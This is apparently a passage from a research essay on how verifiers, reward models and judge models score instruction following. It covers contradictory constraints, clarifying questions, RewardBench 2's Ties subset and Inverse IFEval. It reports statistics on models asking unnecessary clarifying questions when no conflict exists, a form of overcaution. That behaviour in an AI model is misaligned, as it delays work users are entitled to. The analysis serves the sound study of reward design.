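Verifiers don't reward a policy for pointing out that two constraints contradict each other. If the reward is the number of constraints passed, a five-sentence email that satisfies one of them scores 1 out of 2, while a two-sentence reply that points out the contradiction scores 0. With an all-or-nothing reward, both score 0. Pyatkin and colleagues avoid the problem in IF-RLVR by listing incompatible constraints and never combining them, so their policies are never trained on contradictions.

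Telling a model to check for conflicts helps, but at a price. He, Zhang and colleagues added such an instruction to the prompt and counted how often four models asked for clarification:

| | Conflict, no added instruction | Conflict, with the instruction | No conflict, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
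| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

Every question in the last column is unnecessary. These models are old, and current ones may be better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, but checking this would require a test that includes both.

### Asking or guessing

Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how likely a guess is to be right. Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant's best guess is what the user wants, and let $c$ be the cost to the user of answering a question, as a share of the value of a right response. If the user's reply settles the matter, the assistant should ask when

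$$1 - c > p$$

If a model has a 60% chance of guessing what the user meant, asking a clarifying question is worthwhile as long as the inconvenience to the user is less than 40% of the value of a correct response. A verifier's score doesn't reflect this tradeoff, because the verifier scores the question before the user replies. A reward model that scores one response at a time could learn to score good questions highly, but only if the people or models that labeled its training data did so.

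Judge models seem to undervalue clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues took underspecified prompts from CoCoNot, which RewardBench 2 draws on for its Safety part, and had a judge model score two kinds of response. Responses that covered several readings of the prompt averaged 8.48 out of 10, and responses that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Covering several readings is a careful way to answer, so this doesn't show that the judge prefers a guess. WildBench, a set of real user prompts graded by a judge model, provides more direct evidence. Among the prompts they identified as underspecified, the researchers found six where one model asked a question instead of answering, and the judge preferred the other response in five. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate. RewardBench 2 doesn't test conventional reward models for the same preference, because Malik and colleagues left underspecified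 requests out of its Safety part.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models can recognize ambiguous questions but almost never ask for clarification. Claude models asked most often, on up to about 5% of ambiguous questions given without context.

Training can change this. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) tested a model trained to ask, called PIR, on questions labeled as ambiguous or clear:

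| | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers when the question is clear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% | 55.5% |
| PIR | 49.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% |

PIR's 60% average is a modest result, since a model that never asked for clarification would average 50%. PIR asks about half the time when it should and almost 30% of the time when it shouldn't.

How often a policy asks for clarification depends heavily on its reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) supplements the usual reward for a correct final answer with a bonus that teaches the policy when to ask and a reward for how useful the clarification is. Without these two additions, the policy asked on only 8.7% of ambiguous queries. When only the bonus was removed, the policy asked much less often, and the share of its questions that failed roughly doubled. In some failures, it wrote a question and then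 answered it itself instead of waiting for the simulated user. If a reward for correct answers doesn't teach a policy to ask, a reward for meeting word limits is even less likely to.

### Questions with several right answers

The Ties part of RewardBench 2 is a partial attempt to test reward models where no single response is best. It has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each with several right answers and several wrong ones. The score combines two checks:

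- Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one.
- The gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

Suppose two reward models give these scores:

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Reward model B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

A and B both rank brown last. A's scores for the right answers differ by at most 0.5, and the lowest is 1.5 above brown's, so A passes both checks. B's scores for the right answers differ by up to 1.8, and violet's is only 0.2 above brown's, so B fails the second check. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, B's scores imply that a judge would prefer "red" to "violet" 86% of the time, though neither is better.

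This matters more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N selection, where any correct answer is good enough. A policy trained with B would learn to say "red" almost as strongly as it learned to avoid "brown". Malik and colleagues included the second check so that a high score means the reward model favors correct answers over incorrect ones more strongly than it favors one correct answer over the others.

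The 21 leading reward models scored between 67.2 and 90.6 on Ties, where the right answers are all equally good for every user. But the best response to the tiramisu request depends on the user, because one would prefer the short recipe and another the long one.

A reward model could represent such a split by giving the two responses similar scores, but existing ones don't seem to do this. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap in reward predicts strong disagreement among annotators. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 0.494 and a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model scored 0.400. They then trained a reward model to predict a range of rewards for each response instead of one number. It scored 0.615, which is better than chance but still weak, and it predicted individual annotators' choices as accurately as a standard reward model.

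### Instructions that go against training habits

Judgment can also mean following an instruction that looks wrong. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against what models usually learn from example responses. Some require deliberate typos, code without comments, or advice without lists or paragraph breaks. Others require the model to get exactly five of ten easy questions wrong.

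One type, Question Correction, requires the model to depart from the literal request. In one example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must calculate how many they assemble together in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options are 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. A good response points out that no option is correct. A program that checked only whether the response chose one of the four options would fail that response and pass any guess.

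These are some of the English results, graded by judge models:

| | Deliberately wrong answers | Question Correction | All eight types |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 78.9 | 56.7 | 75.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 90.3 | 29.6 | 67.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.6 | 65.9 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (thinking) | 58.4 | 5.9 | 54.2 |

Across 22 models, the correlation between the two skills is only 0.07, so models that are better at obeying strange instructions are little or no better at noticing faulty questions. English Question Correction has only 45 items, which makes individual scores uncertain by about seven points, but many differences between models are much larger.

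Rankings also changed between benchmarks. The version of Qwen3-235B-A22B without written reasoning was fifth on IFEval but 15th on Inverse IFEval. Inverse IFEval doesn't claim that its instructions are useful in practice, and compares them to the puzzles in an IQ test. Like the other benchmarks, it leaves out unclear cases, because experts removed vague or contradictory questions.

### Constraints as evidence of what the user wants

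A defender of constraint tests can reply that an explicit constraint is good evidence of intent. People rarely type "at most 100 words" without a reason, and an assistant that overrides such instructions based on its own judgment would be irritating. Pyatkin and colleagues note that users naturally put constraints in their prompts, and collected some of their constraint types by asking people what they had tried with language models.

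The reply is convincing when $p$, the chance that the user wants the literal reading, is close to 1. For a plain word limit, $p$ might be 0.98, and then a clarifying question is worthwhile only if it barely inconveniences the user. $p$ is likely to be that high when the user wrote the constraint for this request, its meaning is clear, a good answer can satisfy it, and nothing else in the conversation contradicts it. A reward model that prefers a response that violates the constraint is then usually wrong.

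The tiramisu request doesn't meet these conditions, because the user may not have realized how much the rule would cut from the recipe. The request for both five and ten sentences doesn't either, because the user can't want both. Choosing one of the four options in the television question would follow the format but give the user a wrong answer.

Most IFBench prompts also fail one of the conditions, though for a different reason. Real users wrote the requests, but researchers added the constraints, so no user wanted an answer in the form the prompt requires. The prompts can still test whether a model is able to follow a constraint, but they can't provide evidence about when a user would want it to.
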